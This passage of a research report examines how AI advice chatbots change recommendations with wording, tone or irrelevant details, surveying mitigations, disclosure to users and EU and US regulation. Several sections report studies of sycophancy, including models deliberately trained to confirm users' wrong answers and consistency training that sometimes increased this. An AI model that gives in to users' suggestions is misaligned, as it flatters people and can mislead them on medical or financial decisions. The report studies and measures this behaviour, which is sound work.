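Every instruction moved the answers further from those the model gave when it really didn't know. The instructions mostly reduced the average differences between groups, and with the redacted version those differences were no longer significant, so the shift does not mean that discrimination doubled. But the instructions also changed how readily the models said yes to anyone, which means that an instruction meant to remove one irrelevant influence can introduce another.

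Sending the redacted text to a fresh copy of the model that has never seen the original does work. If the redaction is complete, the removed details cannot affect the copy's answer. When Christian and Mazor let the models redact the text themselves, GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender, but it left in gendered pronouns in 18% or 33% of cases, depending on the instruction. Qwen did so in 65% or 78%. The models also used the fresh copy in at most about a third of cases, so developers should build this step in rather than leave the choice to the model.

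For opinions, Dubois and colleagues found that turning the user's statement into a question reduced sycophancy more than telling the model to avoid it. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) report in *SWAY* that instructions not to be sycophantic help only moderately and can backfire. In their tests, prompting the model to consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite brought sycophancy close to zero in six models.

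The two studies measured different things, which may be why this seems to conflict with the poor results of "decide as if you did not know". Bhalla and Gligorić compared a model's agreement under opposite suggestions, so a general drift towards "yes" would largely cancel out. Christian and Mazor's measure counts that drift as an error.

The main risk of a neutral summary is that it omits a relevant cue. If a summariser cut "suddenly" as dramatic language, the model giving the advice would receive a description of an ordinary headache instead of an emergency. Such omissions may explain why the medical students in one study recommended self-care more often after reading GPT-4's summaries. Users could correct the summary if they saw it before receiving advice, but they may not know which missing word matters. A second model could compare the summary with the original and list any missing facts.

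### Vote, or average over paraphrases

In majority voting, the system generates several replies to the same prompt and gives the most common answer. The method has a good record on reasoning problems, as Africa and Mani note in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026). It reduces run-to-run variation, but it can widen the gap between the answers given to two users who word the same problem differently.

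Take the chatbot that advises urgent care with probability 0.9 for one wording and 0.6 for another. If *p* is the probability for a single reply, the majority of three replies advises urgent care with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

This gives 0.972 for the first wording and 0.648 for the second. The table shows what happens with more replies.

| Replies per user | First wording | Second wording | Gap (points) |
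|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 60.0% | 30.0 |
| 3 | 97.2% | 64.8% | 32.4 |
| 5 | 99.1% | 68.3% | 30.9 |
| 11 | 99.97% | 75.3% | 24.6 |

The gap eventually closes because both probabilities are above one half. If the second wording had a probability of 0.4, voting would widen the gap from 50 points with one reply to 62 with three and 75 with eleven. With enough votes, one user would almost always get urgent advice and the other almost never would, so each would find the system consistent.

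The system can remove the gap between the two users by drawing replies from both wordings for each of them. If it picks one of the two wordings at random for each reply, the probability of urgent advice is (0.9 + 0.6)/2 = 0.75 for both users. Taking the majority of three such replies raises it to about 0.84. But if urgent care is the right advice, the user with the better wording is worse off than with a single ordinary reply, which would recommend it with probability 0.9.

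A real system has only one user's message, so it has to generate the alternative wordings itself. Suppose it averages over the user's own wording and four paraphrases, and the paraphrases happen to be the same for both users. The original wording then counts for a fifth of the result, and the 30-point gap shrinks to 6 points. Paraphrases of an anxious message may still sound anxious, in which case the gap would shrink less. Paraphrasing also cannot supply a fact that the user left out. The system has to generate four paraphrases and five replies for each question, which makes it slower and more expensive.

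Disagreement between the replies may be more useful than their average, because it can prompt the system to ask a question or choose the safer option. If the system generates one reply to each wording and advises urgent care whenever either reply does, the patient above gets that advice 1 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 96% of the time. This rule also causes more false alarms. If a patient doesn't need urgent care, and the two wordings lead to urgent advice with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, the patient gets that advice 28% of the time.

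### Train the model to be consistent

All of these methods leave the model itself unchanged. Pres and colleagues propose adding a consistency term to the ordinary training objective:

max<sub>θ</sub> [ L(θ) + λ E[φ(x<sub>1</sub>, y<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>, y<sub>2</sub>)] ].

Here *L* is the ordinary objective, such as the log probability of the right answers, where higher is better. The two related prompts are *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, and the model's replies to them are *y*<sub>1</sub> and *y*<sub>2</sub>. The function φ is 0 if the replies are consistent and −1 if they are not, E is the average over possible replies, and λ sets how much consistency counts.

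The table applies this to two wordings of one emergency, with λ set to 1.

| Chance of "go to hospital" for the two wordings | Ordinary term | Consistency term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 48% | −0.79 | −0.52 | −1.30 |
| 67.5% and 67.5% | −0.79 | −0.44 | −1.22 |
| 1% and 1% | −9.21 | −0.02 | −9.23 |

The ordinary term scores the first two models the same, and the consistency term favours the one that treats both patients alike. But on its own, the consistency term would favour the third model, which almost always tells patients with an emergency to stay at home. The ordinary term is needed because it is the only part of the formula that depends on which answer is right. Pres and colleagues suggest either training on both terms together or adding the consistency term afterwards, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

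The studies they cite use a simpler version of this idea. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024), Chua, Rees and colleagues first had GPT-3.5 answer questions normally. They then added a remark in which the user suggested an answer, and trained the model to give its original reply anyway. They chose the suggested answers at random so that some would be correct, because a model that saw only wrong suggestions could learn to reject whatever the user said.

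The table shows how much more often a cue led the model to a particular wrong answer, in percentage points. For "Are you sure?" and the order of options, it shows the percentage of answers that changed. The control model received the same amount of extra training without any cues.

| Cue | Before | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
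| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Irrelevant fact | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Flawed argument | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of the options | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight cues not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

The training also reduced sensitivity to most cues that the model had not seen, though unevenly. It had almost no effect on sensitivity to order, possibly because order is not a separate piece of text that the model can ignore. Emotional tone and repeated typing errors are also spread through the whole message, so the method might work less well on them. When Chua and colleagues trained the model with a single phrasing of the suggestion instead of many, the average reduction for unseen cues fell from 37% to 20%.

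GPT-3.5 is out of date, but Irpan, Turner and colleagues applied the same method to newer models in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). In the table, "Resisted" is the percentage of questions on which the model did not choose the wrong answer the user had suggested. "Accuracy" is for the same questions without a suggestion.

| Model | Resisted, before | Resisted, after | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after |
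|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 61.0 | 61.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 76.9 | 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 65.9 | 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 81.4 | 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 90.3 | 89.1 |

The four Gemma models improved by about 10 to 13 points without losing accuracy. Gemini had less room to improve and gained only 3 points, while its accuracy fell by about 1. The model has to learn from its own current answers, because training on older ones can seriously damage it. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on answers from GPT-3.5, its accuracy fell to 66.4% and it resisted suggestions less often than before.

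They also trained models to produce nearly the same internal vectors with and without the suggestion. Liu and Chu had done something similar by replacing the vectors directly. Training on the vectors worked about as well as training on the replies. But in Gemma 3 4B, training on the replies moved the vectors further apart while making the model less sensitive. This is some evidence against Liu and Chu's view that the distance between vectors causes the sensitivity, although general changes during training may have added to that distance.

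### When consistency training increases agreement

Consistency training copies the model's existing behavior, including its faults. Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, demonstrated this with models they had deliberately made sycophantic. They trained the models on arithmetic problems in which the user proposed a correct answer and the model confirmed it. The models then began to confirm wrong answers too. Further training with various consistency methods reduced this fault in only 25% of 174 runs. Chua and colleagues' method increased it by an average of 10 percentage points, though not reliably, and training internal vectors increased it by 19.

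Africa and Mani attribute the conflict with Irpan and colleagues' results to the models each team started with. Irpan and colleagues began with ordinary models, which usually answered well when the user expressed no opinion, so the training spread good answers. The deliberately sycophantic models often gave sycophantic answers even to neutral prompts, and the training spread those instead. The increase also depended on earlier training. It averaged about 20 points in a Llama model that had learned only from text and was close to zero in the version already trained to follow instructions. Most chatbots have been trained to follow instructions, so a large increase is less likely in them. Africa and Mani still recommend reducing sycophancy before consistency training and testing for it again afterwards.

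They also tested models that had learned a false association between certain words in restaurant reviews, such as "ambiance", and the rating. This test is closer to the problem of irrelevant details in advice. Five of the consistency methods helped in half of the runs and hurt in the other half. The training that pairs prompts with and without a cue helped in 14 of 20 runs, which could be chance.

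### Are larger or reasoning models less sensitive?

There is little direct evidence on whether larger or more capable models give less sensitive advice, and the related evidence is mixed. Among the models Irpan and colleagues tested without extra training, the large Gemma 2 resisted wrong suggestions much more often than the small one. Part of that difference reflects knowledge, because a model that knows more is less likely to choose the suggested wrong answer through its own error. The large Gemma 3 was more accurate than the large Gemma 2 but resisted slightly less often. In Christian and Mazor's experiment, race and gender moved GPT-4.1's log-odds almost three times as far as those of the much smaller Qwen model, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

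A falling flip rate may also be misleading. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that the rate combines how far a remark moves the model with how firmly the model held its answer, and that training after the text-learning stage mostly changes the firmness. A newer model that is more certain in most cases would therefore flip less often even if a relative's remark shifted its log-odds just as far, and it could still be unreliable in close cases.

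Reasoning before answering does not reliably help either. Of the ten OpenAI models in the triage study, GPT-5.1 Thinking had the lowest agreement between identical runs. In the comparison with physicians, DeepSeek-R1-32B lost slightly more accuracy in the stable cases than Qwen2.5-32B. The DeepSeek model is probably a version of that Qwen model trained to reason, so the two are fairly comparable.

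One reason may be that a model can reason its way to the answer a cue suggests. Chua and colleagues found that in 27.2% of GPT-3.5's responses to one set of questions, the reasoning was logically valid but supported the wrong answer suggested by the cue. Consistency training lowered this to 15.1%. More reasoning may still improve the advice, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol's choices between people, animals and objects at risk, but that test measured the quality of the choices, not their sensitivity to wording. Developers could find out how reasoning affects sensitivity in their own product by running the same pairs of messages with reasoning switched on and off.

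### The cost of too little sensitivity

A stable answer can still be wrong. None of these methods gives the model medical knowledge it lacks, and consistent errors are harder to find because there is no variation to draw attention to them.

A system can also easily become insensitive to facts that matter. In one of Africa and Mani's training pairs, the neutral prompt asks whether to leave a small emergency fund in a savings account, and the second version adds that the user is willing to take significant risks for higher returns. The training teaches the model to answer as if the added sentence were not there. This makes sense for a model that tends to give reckless financial advice, but an ordinary financial adviser should take the user's attitude to risk into account, even if the right advice about an emergency fund is usually to keep it safe.

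Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models might learn to ignore too much, and that their tests for this were not exhaustive. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) similarly warns that a model trained not to give in to users may also stop responding to good reasons. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) points out that common measures of sycophancy score how much a model gives in to the user, with zero as the best result, so they cannot detect a model that has overcorrected and become biased against the user.

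Developers can guard against this by rewarding both kinds of behaviour. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) trained five models with separate rewards for, among other things, resisting pressure and staying faithful to the evidence in the prompt. The training reduced one type of sycophancy by up to 17 points, though it had not included that type of pressure. Training data about a headache could include one pair of messages in which adding a sister's opinion, "it's just a migraine", should leave the advice unchanged, and another in which adding her observation, "it came on within seconds", should make the advice more urgent.

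## What should users be told, and does telling them help?

None of these methods removes input sensitivity completely, so developers also have to decide what to tell users. In experiments, general warnings hardly changed people's judgements, while hedged wording and seeing conflicting answers made people somewhat less likely to accept wrong answers. But users can't learn from a hedge or a general warning that rewording their message would have changed the advice. They could learn this from a notice about their own message, but none of the experiments below tested one.

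| What the user gets | What it shows about input sensitivity | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Standing warning | At most, that the problem exists | Whether it affects this reply |
| Confidence statement | Nothing directly | Whether another wording would bring equally confident, opposite advice |
| Several answers side by side | The effect of wording, but only if the system rewords the message | Facts missing from every version |
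| Facts that would change the advice | Which omissions matter | The effect of tone or spelling |
| Notice triggered by rewording | That the advice on this message is unstable | Facts missing from every version |
| Referral to a person | Nothing | Whether the AI advice was unstable |

### Standing warnings

The largest experiment on warnings concerned sycophancy, not input sensitivity. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. One group saw no banner above the chat, and a second saw a banner stating that the chatbot was AI. The third group's banner added that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the fourth group's also mentioned harm to relationships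 and well-being.

The plain AI label, which some legislative proposals would require, had no detectable effect. The two sycophancy warnings slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their wish to use it again, by at most 0.18 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, if ratings were normally distributed, a random person who saw the warning would trust the chatbot less than a random person who saw none about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect. Neither warning detectably changed how right people thought they were or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

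The warnings may still have improved those judgements slightly. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat an effect as negligible only if the 95% interval excluded an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations, and just one of the four comparisons between a sycophancy warning and no banner met that condition. But a small benefit would do little for someone with a brain haemorrhage whom a chatbot has told to rest.

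Disclaimers can also make a system seem more trustworthy. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a small exploratory study with 52 participants, reports no significant effect of a disclaimer's position, but one participant said that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations and increased their confidence. The ratings are hard to interpret because people rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 on a five-point scale even when there was no disclaimer, compared with 3.40 when it was in bold.

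Explaining the underlying problem may not change people's judgement either. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) reports a study in which lay people were taught that equally good models can make different predictions about the same person. Their overall ratings of fairness did not change significantly, though they had strong views on how developers should resolve such disagreements.

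A warning that "a different wording may bring different advice" would be accurate, but it would not help users decide which advice to follow, and it might encourage some to reword a question until they get the answer they want.

### Confidence is not stability

Suppose two users describe the same symptoms in different words, and a chatbot tells one to go to hospital and the other to stay at home, each with 95% confidence. The confidence figure doesn't show either user that the advice depended on the wording.

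*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) makes a similar distinction for diagnostic models, between whether a prediction is correct and whether an equally valid model would have made a different one. A language model's stated confidence may not be a good guide even to correctness. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) concludes that confidence ratings reflect how committed a model is to its answer more than whether the answer is right.

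Statements of uncertainty affect what people do. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 US adults eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight. For two groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but…"). Participants could also look things up.

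People who saw AI answers with first-person hedges answered 72.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 63.9% for those who saw AI answers without hedges. People who saw impersonal hedges scored 67.9%, which was not a significant improvement over no hedges. People who saw no AI answers did best, at 74.2%, but the search engine that supplied the AI answers was wrong far more often than a good product should be.

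The researchers assigned hedges at random, so right and wrong answers were equally likely to have one. The table compares the percentage of questions people answered correctly with and without a hedge.

| Type of hedge | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 92.2 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 52.0 |
| Impersonal | 94.8 | 83.1 | 32.8 | 48.0 |

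These figures suggest when a hedge is worth adding. Let *w* be the share of hedged answers that are wrong. A first-person hedge gains 8.4 points on wrong answers and loses 3.0 on right ones, so it improves accuracy overall if

8.4w > 3.0(1 − w),

which means that *w* has to exceed about 26%. For the impersonal hedge, the threshold is about 43%. Both are rough, because they come from an exploratory analysis of eight questions, but they show why hedging every reply from a mostly accurate system could do more harm than good.

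The exact phrase used to express confidence also affects how much people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers introduced with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of those introduced with "I am certain it's". The rates for "I'm pretty sure it's" and "I'm fairly sure it's" were 52% and 68%. All the rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the gap between "pretty" and "fairly" could easily be due to chance.

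Percentages avoid this ambiguity. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites earlier research which found that they can improve people's decisions but can also be hard to interpret and act on. More detail does not necessarily help. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty displays at three levels, from single tokens to the whole reply, and found no significant difference in people's confidence in the model's answers.

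### Several answers side by side

In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) tested whether people benefit from seeing a model give conflicting answers. They asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then showed them one, two or three passages based on GPT-3.5's answers. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom and others named Germany.

Among people whose first answer differed from the AI's, 54 of 57 switched to the AI's answer when they saw a single passage or several that agreed. When they saw three passages that disagreed with each other, 38 of 54 switched to the majority answer. Conflicting passages made people less likely to follow the AI, but most still did, even when the majority was wrong. Of 16 people who started with the right answer and then saw two wrong passages and one right one, 11 abandoned their original answer.

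Conflicting passages also lowered people's opinion of the AI's ability. They improved comprehension when people read two passages but had no significant effect with three. Showing two passages may therefore be better than showing three, although a single trivia question is limited evidence for how to design medical or financial advice.

To see input sensitivity, users have to compare answers to different wordings of the same question. Suppose a chatbot advises going to hospital 95% of the time for the user's wording and 5% of the time for an equivalent one. Two replies to the user's wording would conflict only 9.5% of the time, while a reply to one wording would conflict with a reply to the other 90.5% of the time. A "show another answer" button that resubmits the same message would therefore usually fail to reveal the problem.

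### Facts that would change the advice

GPT-4o could have told the Oxford participant with the "terrible headache" that its advice assumed the headache came on gradually, and that a sudden onset would mean going to hospital. Such a statement shows users which of their own facts to check. It is the only form of disclosure in the table that directly addresses omissions.

An ordinary explanation does not do this reliably. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 US adults answered difficult factual questions with the help of prepared AI answers, half of which were wrong. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the AI.

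| What people saw | Agreed when AI was right (%) | Agreed when AI was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2 | 78.2 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4 | 68.2 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9 | 76.9 |

Explanations made people more likely to accept the answer whether it was right or wrong. They also made people less curious. When the AI was right and gave no sources, the share who said they would probably ask a follow-up question fell from 71.4% without an explanation to 28.2% with one. Sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on any. The sources in the experiment were relevant and mostly accurate, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that citations can increase trust even when they support the answer only weakly.

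Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave population figures that put the share at about half. People agreed with the self-contradictory answers 69.7% of the time and with the other explained wrong answers 83.3% of the time. The researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. A single reply rarely contains a similar sign that different wording would have changed the answer.

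A developer can find out which facts matter by changing one fact at a time, resubmitting the message and listing the changes that alter the recommendation. For a headache, the system could add a sudden onset, a fever or a recent head injury. This takes extra computation and covers only the facts that someone thought to include, but it is better than simply asking the model which facts mattered, since the model may give a plausible reason that had no effect. In the drug study, the models mentioned the advertisement in fewer than a third of the responses examined.

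### A notice based on the user's own message

A system can also reword the user's message, generate recommendations for both versions and show a notice if the recommendations differ materially. Replies also vary by chance, so the rule for showing the notice must be chosen carefully. Suppose the system generates five replies to the original and five to one paraphrase. The table compares two cases. In the first, the chatbot advises urgent care 90% of the time for one wording and 60% for the other. In the second, the steady case, it does so 97% of the time for both. The last two columns assume that 5% of messages resemble the first case and the rest resemble the second.

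| Replies that must differ from the majority | Notice in the unstable case | Notice in the steady case | Messages with a notice | Notices that concern an unstable case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 10 | 95% | 26% | 30% | 16% |
| At least 2 of 10 | 78% | 3% | 7% | 54% |

The first rule catches almost every unstable case, but it puts a notice on nearly a third of all messages, and most of these notices are false alarms. The second rule misses about a fifth of the unstable cases, but users are much less likely to learn to ignore its notices.

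Neither rule would necessarily have helped the participant with the "terrible headache", because no paraphrase would have mentioned the sudden onset. The system should therefore run this check and also ask about the facts that matter most.

### Referral to a person

A nurse or financial adviser can ask what the user left out, but a referral helps only if the user acts on it and the professional judges the case independently. When small input changes alter the chatbot's advice, an immediate referral would be more useful than the advice in the Oxford reply, which was to consult a professional only if the symptoms persisted or got worse. If the professional sees the chatbot's recommendation first, the wording may influence their decision too.

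*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a field experiment that tested whether an arbitrary difference between models affected college admission decisions. The researchers randomly chose which of two equally accurate models' scores each reviewer saw. A health service could run a similar test by randomly showing triage nurses a chatbot's reply to one of two equivalent messages and comparing their decisions.

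### Objections to telling users

One objection is that people ignore warnings, which the sycophancy experiment partly supports. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that generic warnings may fail because people do not feel that the risk applies to them. A rare notice about the user's own message might avoid this problem, but that is a conjecture. The notice would also have to help the user decide what to do. *U-Lens* (2026), a study of how people handle uncertainty in long AI replies, separates interpreting the uncertainty, evaluating it and deciding what to do. A user who learns only that the wording affected the advice still has to do all three.

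The more serious danger is that people will discard good advice. If urgent care is right in both cases in the table above, about 26% of the replies to messages that trigger a notice under the second rule would be wrong. That is roughly the break-even point for a first-person hedge and well below the one for an impersonal hedge. If users react to the notice as Kim and colleagues' participants reacted to hedges, a notice that only casts doubt on the reply might not help. The notice should instead direct the user to the safer action, which in this case is also the right one.

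Disclosure can also shift responsibility to the user. Some participants in the hedging study thought the AI expressed uncertainty to avoid liability, and one said the uncertainty was there "to absolve it of responsibility". A company that knows its advice changes with the wording should correct this even if it tells users about it. It should resolve conflicting answers itself where it can, ask for missing facts, and use a safe default if the conflict remains, rather than leave a frightened patient to choose between two answers.

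The last objection is that the check described above takes more computation and time. It needs ten replies instead of one, plus a paraphrase and a comparison. Users also need more time. In the hedging study, people spent about 23 seconds longer on questions with an impersonal hedge, and *Signals, Evidence, and Context* notes that designs that make people stop and think may reduce overreliance but require more effort. Developers can limit the check to questions with serious consequences. They can also show emergency advice immediately and run the check only when the first reply recommends something less urgent, because delay is most dangerous in an emergency.

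### Two illustrations

The two examples below use invented results. Both involve the chatbot from the discussion of testing, which advises urgent care 90% of the time for one wording of a headache message and 60% of the time for another. Urgent care is the right advice for both wordings.

Illustration of a notice to the user:

> Please seek urgent medical care now. We checked two wordings of your message, and 3 of the 10 replies said you could wait, so please do not rely on this chatbot to decide whether you can. Tell the medical staff how quickly the headache came on.

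The notice starts with the action in case the user stops reading. It contains no confidence percentage and no request to choose between the replies. Its last sentence helps the user pass on a fact that the original message may have left out.

Illustration of a published summary:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| System and date | ExampleTriage 2.1, normal settings, tested 5 October 2026 |
| Perturbations | Tone ("It hurts" becomes "Honestly, it hurts!!") and stated gender |
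| Equivalence | A clinician confirmed that the medical facts stayed the same |
| Runs | 30 for each combination of tone and gender, 120 in total |
| Material change | Any change between urgent care and less urgent advice |
| Flip rate for tone, one run each | 42%, compared with 33% when resubmitting the same wording |
| Flip rate for tone, most likely recommendation | 0% |
| Urgent care advised | 90% with neutral tone, 60% with emotional tone (gap of 30 points, 95% interval 15 to 45) |
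| Worst case | 57%, for a woman with emotional tone |
| Subgroups | Tone lowered the rate from 90% to 57% for women and from 90% to 63% for men |

A real summary would cover many cases and include directional tests. Few patients would read it, but a clinic could use it to decide whether to recommend the chatbot, and a journalist or regulator could repeat the test. The summary should also give the margin of error for the subgroup result. Tone appears to have affected the advice to women by about 7 points more than the advice to men, but with 30 runs per combination the 95% margin is about 29 points either way. Neither the company nor a critic could use this evidence to establish whether the chatbot treats women and men equally.

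## What do laws, regulators and standards require?

None of the main rules on AI advice in the EU, the US, the UK or Australia explicitly requires a company to test whether rewording a message changes the recommendation, or to tell the end user if it does. Several require testing or robustness in general terms, which a regulator could interpret to include reworded messages. The most direct official mention of paraphrases is in a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) discussion paper, which has no legal force.

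| Rules | Advisory systems covered | What companies must or should test | Who receives the information | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Uses such as credit scoring and emergency triage, and many medical devices | Robustness | Organisations that use the system, and authorities | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| US medical device rules | Software with a medical purpose, except some tools for professionals | Performance in the intended use | The FDA, and users through labelling | Now |
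| Australian guide on digital advice | Licensed automated financial advice | Algorithms, before launch and regularly afterwards | The regulator, if it asks | Since 2016 |
| US guidance on robo-advisers | Registered automated investment advisers | Algorithms and questionnaires | Clients, about the algorithm's limitations | Since 2017 |
| UK Consumer Duty | Authorised financial firms | Outcomes for customers | Customers, but not about robustness | Since 2023 |
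| NIST and ISO documents | Any, voluntarily | Robustness, by various methods | Nobody in particular | Now |

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts most duties on the provider, the company that develops a system and places it on the market. The main robustness rule applies only to high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must reach an "appropriate" level of robustness and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, particularly those from interaction with people.

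A misspelled or oddly phrased message plausibly counts as such an error, but the article doesn't mention rewording. Its paragraph on adversarial examples concerns outsiders who attack the system, not a patient who types "stif".

"Consistently" could refer to average performance or to individual recommendations. A provider that measured only average accuracy could call a system consistent even if its advice often changed with the wording. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds they set in advance. These could include a flip rate, but don't have to.

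Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy. Under Article 13, they must also state the level of robustness the provider has tested and any known or foreseeable circumstances that might affect it. A provider that knows typing errors change its triage advice should therefore say so in the instructions. But Article 13 addresses them to deployers, such as the hospital or bank that uses the system. A patient at home is not a deployer, because the Act's definition excludes personal, non-professional use.

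The Act does not require anyone to pass the robustness results on to end users. Deployers must tell people when certain high-risk systems are used in decisions about them, and some people can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main reasons for a decision. Like the reasons models gave in the drug advertisement study, that explanation does not necessarily reveal what made the difference to the decision.

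Medical devices may be a partial exception. EU device law generally requires instructions that the intended user can understand, and these must cover remaining risks. If the user is a patient and the manufacturer has identified sensitivity to wording as a remaining risk, the instructions should arguably mention it.

### Which advice is high-risk in the EU?

Annex III of the Act lists the stand-alone uses that count as high-risk, including assessing people's creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, deciding on access to public benefits and triaging emergency patients. A system isn't high-risk merely because it operates in a listed sector, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out. Ordinary investment advice is not on the list. The entry on law covers systems that help courts interpret facts and law, so it does not cover a chatbot that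 helps a tenant understand a lease.

An AI system can also be high-risk because it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment before sale. Under EU device law, most software that supports decisions about diagnosis or treatment needs such an assessment. A symptom checker sold for that purpose would therefore usually be high-risk, even if it doesn't count as an emergency triage system under Annex III.

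General chatbots mostly fall outside these categories because the Act classifies a system by the purpose its provider intends, as shown by materials such as its instructions and advertising. A chatbot does not become high-risk just because many people ask it about headaches. If a hospital adopted the same chatbot to triage emergency patients, the new purpose could make the system high-risk and make the hospital its legal provider.

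Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties to document their models' capabilities and limitations for companies that build on them. Chatbot providers must also make sure users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A plain AI label does not inform users about input sensitivity, and it had no detectable effect in the experiment on warning labels.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review names medical devices among the products with the later date.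 Systems already on the market by the relevant date may stay exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities have a separate deadline.

The revised Product Liability Directive, another EU law, could put pressure on developers sooner. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If someone with a plausible claim sues over an injury, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which might include test results. The directive doesn't require testing, and it doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it would not help someone whose chatbot recommended a poor investment.

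### Medical software in the United States

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance issued on 29 January 2026, the FDA explains an exception in US law for certain tools that advise health professionals. The software must meet all four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
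- It works with medical information about a patient, or general medical information such as guidelines.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

The last condition offers little protection against input sensitivity, because medically sound reasons don't show whether an irrelevant remark decided the recommendation. Yet a tool that meets all four conditions is not a device, so the FDA's device rules don't require its maker to test for input sensitivity. The National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that the agency will also ease enforcement for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a professional, even though such software doesn't fully fit the exception.

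This exception does not cover software for patients, which remains a device if it has a medical purpose. The FDA chooses not to enforce the device rules for some lower-risk functions, and a separate policy covers low-risk wellness products that encourage a healthy lifestyle. A chatbot that suggests a regular bedtime could fit the wellness policy, but one that tells a person with chest pain whether to go to hospital almost certainly could not.

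The regulatory status of a general chatbot is unsettled because it can do both in the same conversation. OpenAI states that ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. That statement matters but is not necessarily decisive, since the FDA can also consider how a company promotes its product and the circumstances in which people use it. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency's latest paper leaves open which generative AI functions are devices at all.

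Manufacturers of software that is a medical device generally have to validate its design under actual or simulated conditions of use. Real patients misspell words and leave out symptoms, so a realistic validation should include such messages, but the rule doesn't explicitly require this. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) has more detailed recommendations for AI, but it is still a draft and would not be binding even in final form. The draft includes a warning that devices can be sensitive to differences in input data, and that some changes "may not be evident to users". This warning concerns data drift, for example when a hospital replaces the scanner that supplies the images, rather than sensitivity to small input changes.

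### The FDA's proposal to test paraphrases

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which outlines ten areas for testing a device before sale. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Innolitics, lists repeated runs, paraphrases, input order and long conversations under one of these areas, "robustness, reliability, reproducibility".

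Other areas cover faults that often accompany input sensitivity. Testers would check whether the device asks follow-up questions, which GPT-4o failed to do in the headache case, and whether it works equally well for people with different dialects and literacy levels. They would also count unnecessary referrals as errors, so a device could not pass by sending everyone to the emergency department. They would test the finished device as patients use it, including its hidden instructions, not just the underlying model.

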